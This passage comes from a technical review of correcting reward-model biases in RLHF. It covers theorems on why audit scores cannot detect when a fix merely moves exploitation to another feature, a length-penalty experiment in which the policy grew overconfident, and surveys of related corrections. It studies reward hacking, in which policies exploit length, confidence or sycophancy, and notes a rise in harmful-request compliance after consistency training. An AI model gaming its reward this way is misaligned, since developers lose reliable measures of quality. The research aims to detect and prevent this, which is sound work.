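Lamparth and colleagues recommend this rescaled version as the default because it separates the effect of removing a feature from the effect of optimizing less strongly. Their definitions work with either version, but a claim of clean success or overcorrection means little unless the developer also reports how the correction changed the scale.

Oddly, the definitions count any change in another spurious feature as redirection, even a decrease. With a covariance of +0.5 between length and confidence, the unrescaled correction lowers mean confidence from 1.0 to 0.5. This weakens both biases, but the outcome still belongs in the right-hand column. The proof of the theorem in the next part also uses a positive covariance, so the policy in its "substitution" case shows less of the second spurious feature after the correction. The proof works equally well with a negative covariance.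 In practice, though, developers should report which way each feature moved.

### Why audit scores cannot separate the outcomes

Suppose the developer of the example evaluates the correction on a benchmark in which length, confidence and quality are independent, each with variance 1. The results look excellent:

| Score on the benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Measured reliance on length | 1.0 | 0 |
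| Measured reliance on confidence | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlation of the learned reward with quality | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Pairs ranked correctly by quality | 73% | 85% |

None of these numbers depends on the reference policy, so they are the same for all four policies. Yet with $\beta$ held at 1, quality falls for two of them.

Lamparth and colleagues' first theorem generalizes this. For any $\beta$, they keep the audit distribution, the learned reward, the correction, the true reward and the features fixed, and construct four reference policies that lead respectively to clean success, success with redirection, harmful substitution and overcorrection. On the audit distribution, the learned and corrected rewards, the true reward and the features have the same joint distribution in all four cases, so any score calculated from that joint distribution is also the same. This covers ranking accuracy,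 win rates on fixed pairs, style-controlled accuracy and any combination of them.

Access to the true reward does not help, because the developer learns how good each audited response is but not how length and quality are related in the reference policy's responses. Adding sycophancy tests to a benchmark fails for the same reason, since it adds cases to the audit distribution but no information about the policy.

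The theorem shows that the four cases can exist, but not how often real corrections fall into each. It also requires an audit distribution that differs from the reference policy's own responses. A developer who instead audits the reference policy's responses and knows $\beta$ can weight each one by $\exp(r/\beta)$, then by $\exp(r'/\beta)$, to estimate both optimized policies without training either. This works only under mild optimization. For the original reward in the fourth row, by the standard formula for weighted samples, 1,000 responses are equivalent to about 95 unweighted ones at $\beta = 1$. At $\beta = 0.5$ they are equivalent to less than one, because the optimized policy mostly writes responses that the reference policy almost never writes.

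Whether a correction helps can depend on the audit set. In one of Lamparth and colleagues' simulations, the learned reward includes the square of length, so the best linear fit depends on which lengths the audit set covers. When the audit set's average length is 0 on a standardized scale, the measured reliance on length is 1.0, and subtracting it lowers the true reward (harmful substitution). When the average is −1.5, the measured reliance is −1.4, because among such short responses a longer one has a smaller square. Subtracting this negative amount adds a bonus for length, which raises the true reward because long responses happen to be better in this simulation (success with redirection).

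Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, also conclude that developers cannot judge a reward model by accuracy alone or apart from the policy it trains, but for a different reason. How quickly a policy improves depends on reward variance, which is how much the scores vary among responses the policy is likely to write. A reward model that scores three likely responses 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 may rank them perfectly and still give the policy almost nothing to learn from.

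"What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher? An Optimization Perspective" proves a lower bound on the time a policy needs to raise its true reward by a given amount. The bound is proportional to the reward variance raised to the power $-1/3$, so dividing the variance by 1,000 makes the bound ten times as large. A policy can therefore improve far more slowly with a perfectly accurate reward model than with a very inaccurate one, and a reward model that suits one policy can be nearly useless for another. The proofs of these two results assume a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every response, but experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters agreed with the theory.

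Audit scores still have some value. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that accuracy and policy performance are positively correlated, although reward models of similar accuracy can produce policies of different quality. Lamparth and colleagues give the rank correlations from that study as 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. Accuracy is thus reasonable evidence about which of several reward models is better overall, but much weaker evidence about what a particular correction did.

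### What the policy's own responses add

The second theorem shows that the developer can always identify the outcome if they also have the joint distribution of the same quantities in the responses of both optimized policies and know which of the listed features are spurious. In the fourth row of the example, the developer could sample from the two policies and see confidence rise by 0.5 and quality fall by 0.3, which is harmful substitution. They would not need to know the covariances or the formula for the learned reward.

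The proof is short because the outcomes are defined only by changes in averages, which can be calculated from the two sets of responses. The theorem is therefore nearly a restatement of the definitions. It is useful in practice because it identifies a sufficient set of measurements, whereas the first theorem shows that a large class of measurements is insufficient.

Real measurements have sampling error, so Lamparth and colleagues treat a change as zero when it lies within a chosen margin. With 400 responses from each policy in the example, a 95% margin is about 0.14. The fall of 0.3 in quality is clear, but a fall of 0.1 would count as no change. Tracking more features also produces more false alarms. If ten independent features have not changed, the chance that at least one exceeds its 95% margin is 40%. Lamparth and colleagues do not correct for this, because they would rather raise a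 false alarm than miss a substitution.

Both theorems extend in part to direct preference optimization. A policy trained this way is the exact optimum for its implicit reward, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The positive theorem applies to any two policies, however they were produced. The negative theorem extends to corrections that edit the implicit reward directly, if adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores doesn't affect the benchmark. Most length corrections for direct preference optimization change the training loss instead. Lamparth and colleagues expect the same limit to hold for these but do not prove it.

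### What a certificate covers

The positive theorem requires a complete list of spurious features. Suppose flattery also varies in the first row of the example and has a covariance of −0.4 with length. Deleting the length term then raises average flattery by 0.4. A developer who tracks only length, confidence and quality would miss this increase and report that the correction worked. Lamparth and colleagues accept this limit and say that even a correction for several features can certify only "no substitution within the measured panel". Automated searches can add candidate features to the panel, but developers have to measure them again in the policy's own responses.

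An incomplete list of features matters less for detecting harm, because a drop in quality shows that the correction has failed even if nobody knows which feature changed. But detecting the drop requires a good measure of the true reward, and developers often rely on another language model's judgment. Suppose that, in the fourth row, the judge adds 0.8 points for each unit of confidence. Quality falls by 0.3, but the judge adds 0.4 for the extra confidence, so the harmful substitution looks like a gain of 0.1. A developer who has not thought of confidence will neither track it nor check whether the judge favors it, so the same oversight can undermine both the list of features and the measure of quality.

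The outcomes also depend only on averages. If a correction makes a policy more confident about medicine and less confident about programming by the same amount, average confidence does not change, so the change does not count as redirection under the theory. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge the problem but consider it minor in practice because most published corrections target biases that shift the average. That defense is weaker for biases nobody has listed, such as the preference for triple spaces, which almost disappeared when averaged over topics.

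The theory generally counts partly relevant features as relevant, which causes a different problem. Suppose a little confidence is useful, so that the true reward is $q + 0.1c$. The learned reward still overvalues confidence fivefold. In the fourth row, confidence rises by 0.5 as before, and the true reward falls by 0.25 instead of 0.3. But the theory no longer includes the rise in confidence, so the outcome is now classed as overcorrection, even though the two policies are the same as before.

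Lamparth and colleagues describe their classification as conservative, meaning that it misses some substitutions but does not flag clean corrections. This is true of how it handles partly relevant features, but the classification as a whole can flag clean corrections, because it counts a welcome fall in a second bias as redirection and produces false alarms when the panel of features is long.

### What developers should report

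The theory leads to a set of recommendations for anyone who claims to have removed a bias:

- Use the corrected reward model for best-of-N selection or a short reinforcement learning run, and report the change in true reward and in the features that the correction did not target. The panel should include at least length, confidence and sycophancy.
- Estimate the true reward with a judge that does not share the criteria of the reward being optimized.
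- Report the standard deviation of the scores on a fixed set of responses before and after the correction.
- Repeat the test with at least two reference policies from different model families, and give the results separately.
- Fit the correction on at least two audit sets, such as one labelled by people and one by language models, and check whether the outcome changes.
- If the true reward does not rise, try removing only part of the feature's contribution.

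Lamparth and colleagues also recommend subtracting each prompt's average from the scores and the features before measuring reliance, so that differences between prompts don't distort the measurement. Suppose one prompt has responses of 100 and 200 words that score 0 and 1, and another has responses of 300 and 400 words that also score 0 and 1. Within each prompt, 100 extra words add a full point, but a single regression line through all four points rises by only 0.2 per 100 words. A correction based on that line would leave 0.8 of the point in place. Adding a constant to every score for one prompt would also change the line's slope, even though it would not change the optimal policy.

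Testing partial corrections is meant to distinguish two kinds of overcorrection. If removing half of the length term raises the true reward, the full correction went too far. If no fraction helps, Lamparth and colleagues infer that the feature carried real information about quality. The third row of the example is an exception to this inference, as they recognize for their own version of it. Quality falls in proportion to the fraction removed, so no partial correction helps, even though length has no effect on quality. The loss comes entirely from the correlation between length and quality in the reference policy's responses.

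Benchmark developers would have to supply standard reference policies and measure the policies that result. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections and found that none was reported with enough information to certify a clean success. *BiasReducer*, which is not in their survey, comes closer than most. It tests one corrected reward model with two policies from different model families, using both best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning, and uses a separate language model to rate quality, unnecessary verbosity and sycophancy. The ratings do not cover expressed confidence, which rose when Lamparth and colleagues penalized length in their own training experiment.

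## Evidence on whether exploitation moves

In theory, a correction can move exploitation to another feature, but only experiments can show whether real corrections do. In the most direct test so far, Lamparth and colleagues penalized length during training and measured what else changed in the policy.

### A length penalty in reinforcement learning

The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open language model. The reward model was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy found to prefer triple spaces and invented quotations, so the policy had other biases to exploit. The length penalty subtracted $\lambda/100$ points per token from the score.

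The researchers set $\lambda$ to 0, 4 or 8 and trained four policies at each setting, with different random seeds. At $\lambda = 8$, cutting 25 tokens was worth two points. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt (four here) and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

After training, each policy answered 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, which gives no answer options, and stated the probability that each answer was right. A policy's stated confidence is the average of these probabilities. AUROC measures how well the probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a random right answer has a higher stated probability than a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The policies also took MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. To measure sycophancy, the researchers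 challenged the policies' answers and counted how often the policies changed a right answer to a wrong one.

| Measure | Before training | No penalty | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
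| Right answers abandoned when challenged | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

At $\lambda = 8$, the changes in the first four rows are statistically significant. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause the damage. Lamparth and colleagues use TriviaQA accuracy to measure the true reward and treat stated confidence as a spurious feature, so they classify the result as harmful substitution.

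Neither MMLU accuracy nor sycophancy changed reliably. The original model gave in 65% of the time, which left plenty of room for an increase, although the researchers suggest that sycophancy didn't rise because the rate was already so high.

The penalty also did more than cancel a length bias. Training without it made responses only 12 tokens longer, partly because the researchers cut off all training responses at 256 tokens. With $\lambda = 4$, the policy wrote responses about as long as the original model's, and the changes in confidence and accuracy were at most borderline significant. The clear damage appeared at $\lambda = 8$, which made responses much shorter than the original model's. The researchers used fixed values of $\lambda$ instead of estimating how much the reward model relied on length, so the stronger penalty may have been too large.

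### Whether shorter answers are simply less accurate

The fall in accuracy might be due to shorter responses rather than confidence, because a policy that has learned to be brief may have less room to work out an answer. Several measurements are relevant to this explanation, but none settles it.

Lamparth and colleagues do not report how long the TriviaQA answers were, which would be the most useful length to know. The lengths in the table come from open-ended prompts. The TriviaQA test asks for only an answer and a probability, so there should have been little reasoning to cut. If the original model and the penalized policy both wrote a few words per question, a lack of room to reason cannot explain a loss of 15 percentage points.

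The stable MMLU score suggests that the policy kept its knowledge, but it does not show whether brevity hurts answers that need more words, because the policy answers MMLU questions with a single letter, which a length penalty can't shorten.

The fall in AUROC from 0.72 to 0.65 is stronger evidence against the simple explanation. AUROC measures how well the stated probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones, so getting more questions wrong does not by itself lower it. The fall means that the probabilities became less informative. Stated confidence also rose, and there is no obvious reason why less room to think would cause that. But the rise was only about 0.04. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew by 0.19, from 0.24 to 0.43, and lower accuracy accounts for 0.15 of that increase.

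The loss of accuracy also varied greatly between runs. At $\lambda = 8$, the 95% confidence interval is 29% to 52%. With 1,000 questions, sampling error in a single run is only about 1.6 points, so most of this uncertainty comes from differences between the four seeds. Training may have partly broken some of the policies.

Refusals or badly formatted answers could explain part of the loss, since both would count as wrong. Lamparth and colleagues did not tally refusals. They consider an increase in refusals unlikely because rescaling the stated probabilities would not change the fall in accuracy or AUROC, but this does not rule one out. Some answers may also have been unusable. The reported calibration error at $\lambda = 8$ is 0.41, but by the standard formula it cannot be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy on the same answers, which is 0.43, and rounding does not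 quite cover the difference. The figures would fit if about 5% of the answers had no readable probability and counted toward accuracy but not toward calibration. That would explain only a small part of the 15 points.

Lamparth and colleagues argue that confidence rose because the reward model scores confident answers higher, as other reward models do, and the length penalty removed the hedging that had limited the effect of this preference. But hedges take up tokens, so a length penalty rewards dropping them even if confidence doesn't affect the reward model's scores. Both cases meet the definition of substitution, which uses only averages, but correcting the reward model's preference for confidence would help only in the first.

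Two experiments could distinguish the cases. Lamparth and colleagues propose checking whether the reward model scores confident responses higher than hedged ones of the same length to the same prompt. A developer could also train a policy on the length penalty alone and see whether its confidence rises as much.

The experiment covers one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts, although the paper recommends testing at least two reference policies. Later work such as *From Constitutions to Control* cites the paper, but nobody appears to have published a replication or detailed reply as of early December 2026.

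### Two published corrections under best-of-N

Lamparth and colleagues also re-evaluated Huang and colleagues' calibration and Fein and colleagues' projection. The averages match those in Fein and colleagues' best-of-64 comparison, and the two papers share three authors, so this is not an independent replication. The new information is in the results for individual reward models.

On open-ended prompts, calibration reduced the pooled correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037 on average. Within prompts, however, the correlation became negative for three of the reward models and more negative for a fourth. The win rate in the table is the length-adjusted share of comparisons in which the newly selected response beat the one selected by the uncorrected reward model.

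| Reward model | Correlation within prompts, uncorrected | After calibration | Win rate | After projection | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 50.4% | 0.005 | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | 48.7% | −0.011 | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 50.1% | 0.087 | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 48.2% | 0.032 | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 51.2% | 0.041 | 51.8% |

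On mathematics problems, calibration had the opposite side effect. Afterward, the correlation within prompts was positive for all five reward models and stronger than before for the four newer ones. AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%, while the accuracy of the other four changed by at most 0.6 points.

The results support the claim that a correction can look successful on pooled data and fail when a developer uses the reward model. The correlation within prompts is also a poor indicator of response quality. Calibration made this correlation most negative for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, but the responses that model selected improved. AllenAI-Llama-8B selected worse responses after projection, even though its correlation fell almost to zero.

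Most of the differences in win rate are also small. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model's length-adjusted win rate ranged from 23% to 29% when researchers changed only the response length they asked for. A difference of one or two points could therefore partly reflect length. Lamparth and colleagues also ran calibration at only one strength, although Huang and colleagues had found that a higher one worked better on RewardBench.

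Nobody measured confidence, sycophancy or formatting in the selected responses, so harmful substitution or overcorrection could explain the three cases in which quality fell. There could also be a new bias in the cases where quality rose.

### Agreement and length

Substitution is more likely when spurious features are correlated in the policy's own responses. Lamparth and colleagues looked for such a correlation in existing data from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The data include 14,375 responses by eight language models to posts by people whom other users had judged to be at fault. A language-model judge marked 38.7% of the responses as endorsing the poster's behavior.

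Among responses by the same model, after adjusting for the prompt, those that endorsed the author were 124.5 characters shorter on average (95% confidence interval: 108.9 to 140.0). The pattern held for six of the eight models. Telling people tactfully that they are wrong may take more explanation.

The researchers also asked each model a separate question that called for a yes-or-no verdict, which gave them a second measure. Responses from models whose verdict sided with the author were only 15 characters shorter, and the interval just includes zero. The two measures agreed in 72.1% of cases. The verdict is the weaker test because it does not describe the response whose length the researchers measured.

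If a reference policy's agreeable responses are also its shorter ones, removing a length bonus will make the policy more agreeable, just as it raised confidence in the worked example with a covariance of −0.5. However, the data are observational, and the training experiment found no reliable change in sycophancy when responses became shorter. The two results may differ because endorsing someone's behavior and abandoning a right answer when challenged are different things.

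By contrast, Lamparth and colleagues cite Beigi and colleagues (2026), who found that training a policy to exploit either sycophancy or a bias toward wordy responses also made the other bias worse. When two biases rise together, correcting one may reduce both. But a developer cannot assume that sycophancy and wordiness are linked in the same way in every policy.

### A survey of 30 corrections

Lamparth and colleagues then asked whether published papers report enough to tell a clean success from substitution. They surveyed 30 works on correcting reward models or preference training, and none did:

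- Five show the true reward falling in at least one setting.
- Twelve report that the policy improved, but do not track a stated list of other spurious features.
- Thirteen do not isolate the correction's effect on the policy's quality, or do not measure it.

Two of the five failures come from the re-evaluation of calibration and projection, so they are not additional evidence. The other three concern length. Singhal and colleagues (2024) balanced the preference data so that longer responses no longer won more often. The resulting policy won 57% of simulated comparisons with an ordinary one on one dataset, but only 44% on another. When Bu and colleagues (2025) tried the same method, the policy won 25% of comparisons and lost 45%. Its responses averaged 125 tokens, down from 198 before reinforcement learning. As in the GRPO experiment, the harm coincided with responses much shorter than the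 original model's.

The third failure is a length penalty for direct preference optimization by Park and colleagues (2024). At one setting, it lowered the win rate on summaries from about 56% to about 45%. Lamparth and colleagues estimate that this drop is statistically significant, although Park and colleagues say it is not. Changes at other settings were within the margin of error.

Either overcorrection or substitution could explain the loss in all three cases. The survey is therefore good evidence that researchers rarely look for substitution, but little evidence of how common it is. None of the 30 works measured the confidence of the policy's responses, the one feature that moved in the GRPO experiment.

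### Side effects in other training experiments

Miao and colleagues, who developed InfoRM, found that reward hacking persisted under a length penalty. In *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025), they trained several language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with proximal policy optimization (PPO) and used GPT-4 to compare each policy with its starting model throughout training. With an ordinary reward, the policies' win rate rose and then fell sharply. A length penalty made training more stable, but the win rate still declined in the later stages.

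The researchers attribute the remaining decline to habits that a length penalty does not address, such as excessive caution, and give examples. They did not measure whether the penalty made the policy more cautious. The caution may have been there all along, in which case the penalty left that bias in place without moving any exploitation to it. The result differs from the GRPO experiment, in which the penalized policy became too confident. If both are cases of substitution, one cannot predict from the length penalty alone which bias will grow.

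*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested a different kind of correction, consistency training, which teaches a model to respond similarly to related prompts or across different ways of sampling its answers, usually with its own outputs as the targets. Africa and Mani first gave open models one of four flaws, then applied seven versions of the training. The version that worked best against reward hacking trains a model to have the same activations whether or not the prompt contains a misleading cue. It reduced reward hacking by 55.2 percentage points on average but increased sycophancy by 18.8.

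These figures come from separate models, some that had learned to hack rewards and others that had learned to agree with users, so the experiment does not show that any model traded one flaw for the other. Africa and Mani's simpler explanation for the increase is that training the sycophantic models to be consistent with their own answers reinforced their existing tendency to agree with users. The effect averaged 19.8 points in models without earlier preference training and was absent in models with it (−0.2).

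A second result does concern side effects within one model. On a benchmark of harmful requests, the average compliance score rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after consistency training, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. None of the methods targeted this behavior. But further fine-tuning of almost any kind might weaken a model's refusals, so the result is better evidence that a wide range of behaviors should be tested than that exploitation moves from one reward-model bias to another.

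### Image classifiers

The best-known evidence that removing one shortcut strengthens another comes from computer vision. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, trained classifiers on images of cars in which both the background and an object near the car predicted the label. Some methods used labels for only one of these shortcuts and reduced the classifier's reliance on it. According to Lamparth and colleagues, the classifier then lost more accuracy than an ordinarily trained one when the other shortcut was missing, but less when both were missing.

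A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a classifier has to tell city cars from country cars. The background matches the label in 95% of the training images, and so does the nearby object. The classifier also recognizes the right type from the car's shape 90% of the time, and the three cues err independently. If each cue is $+1$ for a city car and $-1$ for a country car, a least-squares fit gives these weights:

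| Cue | Ordinary training | After balancing the backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.42 | 0 |
| Nearby object | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| Shape | 0.20 | 0.32 |

Balancing means choosing the images so that the background no longer predicts the label. The classifier then gives more weight to the two remaining cues, the car and the object beside it. For a city car on a city street with a country object beside it, the ordinary classifier adds the background, object and car terms to get $0.42 - 0.42 + 0.20 = 0.20$, which is correct. After balancing, only the object and car terms remain, and the score is $-0.67 + 0.32 = -0.35$, which is wrong. When the background and the object are both misleading, balancing improves the score from $-0.64$ to $-0.35$, but it is still wrong.

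A reward model retrained to ignore length could likewise give more weight to confidence or formatting. But subtracting a length term from a finished reward model leaves its other weights unchanged. The image experiments are therefore more like corrections that involve retraining, such as the MMD penalty or added training pairs, than like the length penalty in the GRPO experiment.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) points out that real data contain several shortcuts and that any set of edited examples covers only some of them. It also notes that no theory had explained when correcting one shortcut strengthens another. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that most tests check whether a classifier still uses the known shortcuts, but not whether it now uses relevant features or a shortcut that nobody has identified. This problem also affects the evaluation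 of reward models.

### Results that count against substitution

Many corrections, including projection for four of the five reward models above, have improved results without visible signs of substitution. Zhao and colleagues (2026), whose work Lamparth and colleagues surveyed, fit a curve to the relationship between length and reward and train the reward model not to follow it. Length-adjusted win rates rose and responses became shorter in all seven settings they report, which include best-of-N, GRPO and direct preference optimization. After direct preference optimization, scores also rose on two other benchmarks, for conversation and instruction following. At least one of these tests would probably have revealed a serious loss of quality, but they might all have missed a moderate rise in confidence.

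The evidence for *ODIN* (2024), which separates length from quality inside the reward model, is more mixed. In the original experiments, it almost eliminated the correlation between reward and length and greatly improved the policy. Lamparth and colleagues describe two later attempts at using it. In one, the policy won 28% of comparisons with an uncorrected policy and lost 31%, though its responses were also shorter (206 tokens against 261). In the other, its length-adjusted win rate was 12.2%, compared with 19.0% for the uncorrected policy. The model scored 17.0% before training, so the training itself may have failed.

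Some features showed little or no consistent change when researchers did measure them. Under best-of-N selection, harmless requests were refused only 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points more often with Crome, which trains on rewritten answers, than with an ordinary reward model. In Africa and Mani's experiments, models' reliance on planted spurious correlations fell in about half of the runs and rose in the rest.

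Correcting several biases together may leave fewer to exploit. *BiasReducer* compares its best single edit for each dataset with a combination of up to four. On its three bias benchmarks, the single edits achieved 74% to 87% of the combined edits' average gain in accuracy, so the additional edits improved accuracy further.

Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which became overconfident in the GRPO experiment, was one of the two policies that became less wordy and less sycophantic with the edited reward model. The two experiments used different reward models and very different corrections, so it is unclear which difference mattered. But unlike a length penalty, *BiasReducer* can also correct a preference for confidence.

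A more detailed correction can also do less unintended harm. When Wang, Donoway and Murfet reweighted preference data to reduce a reward model's reliance on style, the model became much worse at preferring real answers to needless refusals. They specified that correction with only three numbers, the losses on RM-Bench's Easy, Normal and Hard comparisons. A second version added separate targets for different subjects. It raised accuracy on Hard comparisons by 10.2 points, compared with 14.2 for the first version, and its changes to the training data were less closely tied to length. The researchers regard the second version as the subtler intervention, but they did not train a policy with either reward model.

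Developers can also update the correction during training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) tests one such method, Dynalize, on clinical counseling and creative writing. When the policy trained on the reward model alone, the reward kept rising but scores on separate quality benchmarks began to fall. With evolving penalties, those scores kept improving for much longer, and the final policy scored higher than the first policy's peak. Exploitation may still have moved from one feature to another, but if it did, the penalties limited it enough for quality to rise.

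It may also be possible to limit exploitation without tracking which features a policy exploits. Miao and colleagues noticed that reward hacking tends to occur when a policy's final layer loses an unusual amount of "energy", which they measure by comparing the size of the layer's input and output activations. Their method, EPPO, penalizes this loss instead of any property of the text. In four sets of comparisons with DeepSeek-7B as the starting model, the EPPO policy won 47% to 66% of the time against a policy trained with a length penalty and lost 10% to 18%. GPT-4 also flagged reward hacking in fewer responses from EPPO than from ordinary PPO, but it was checking for common behaviors the researchers had listed, so it could have missed new ones.
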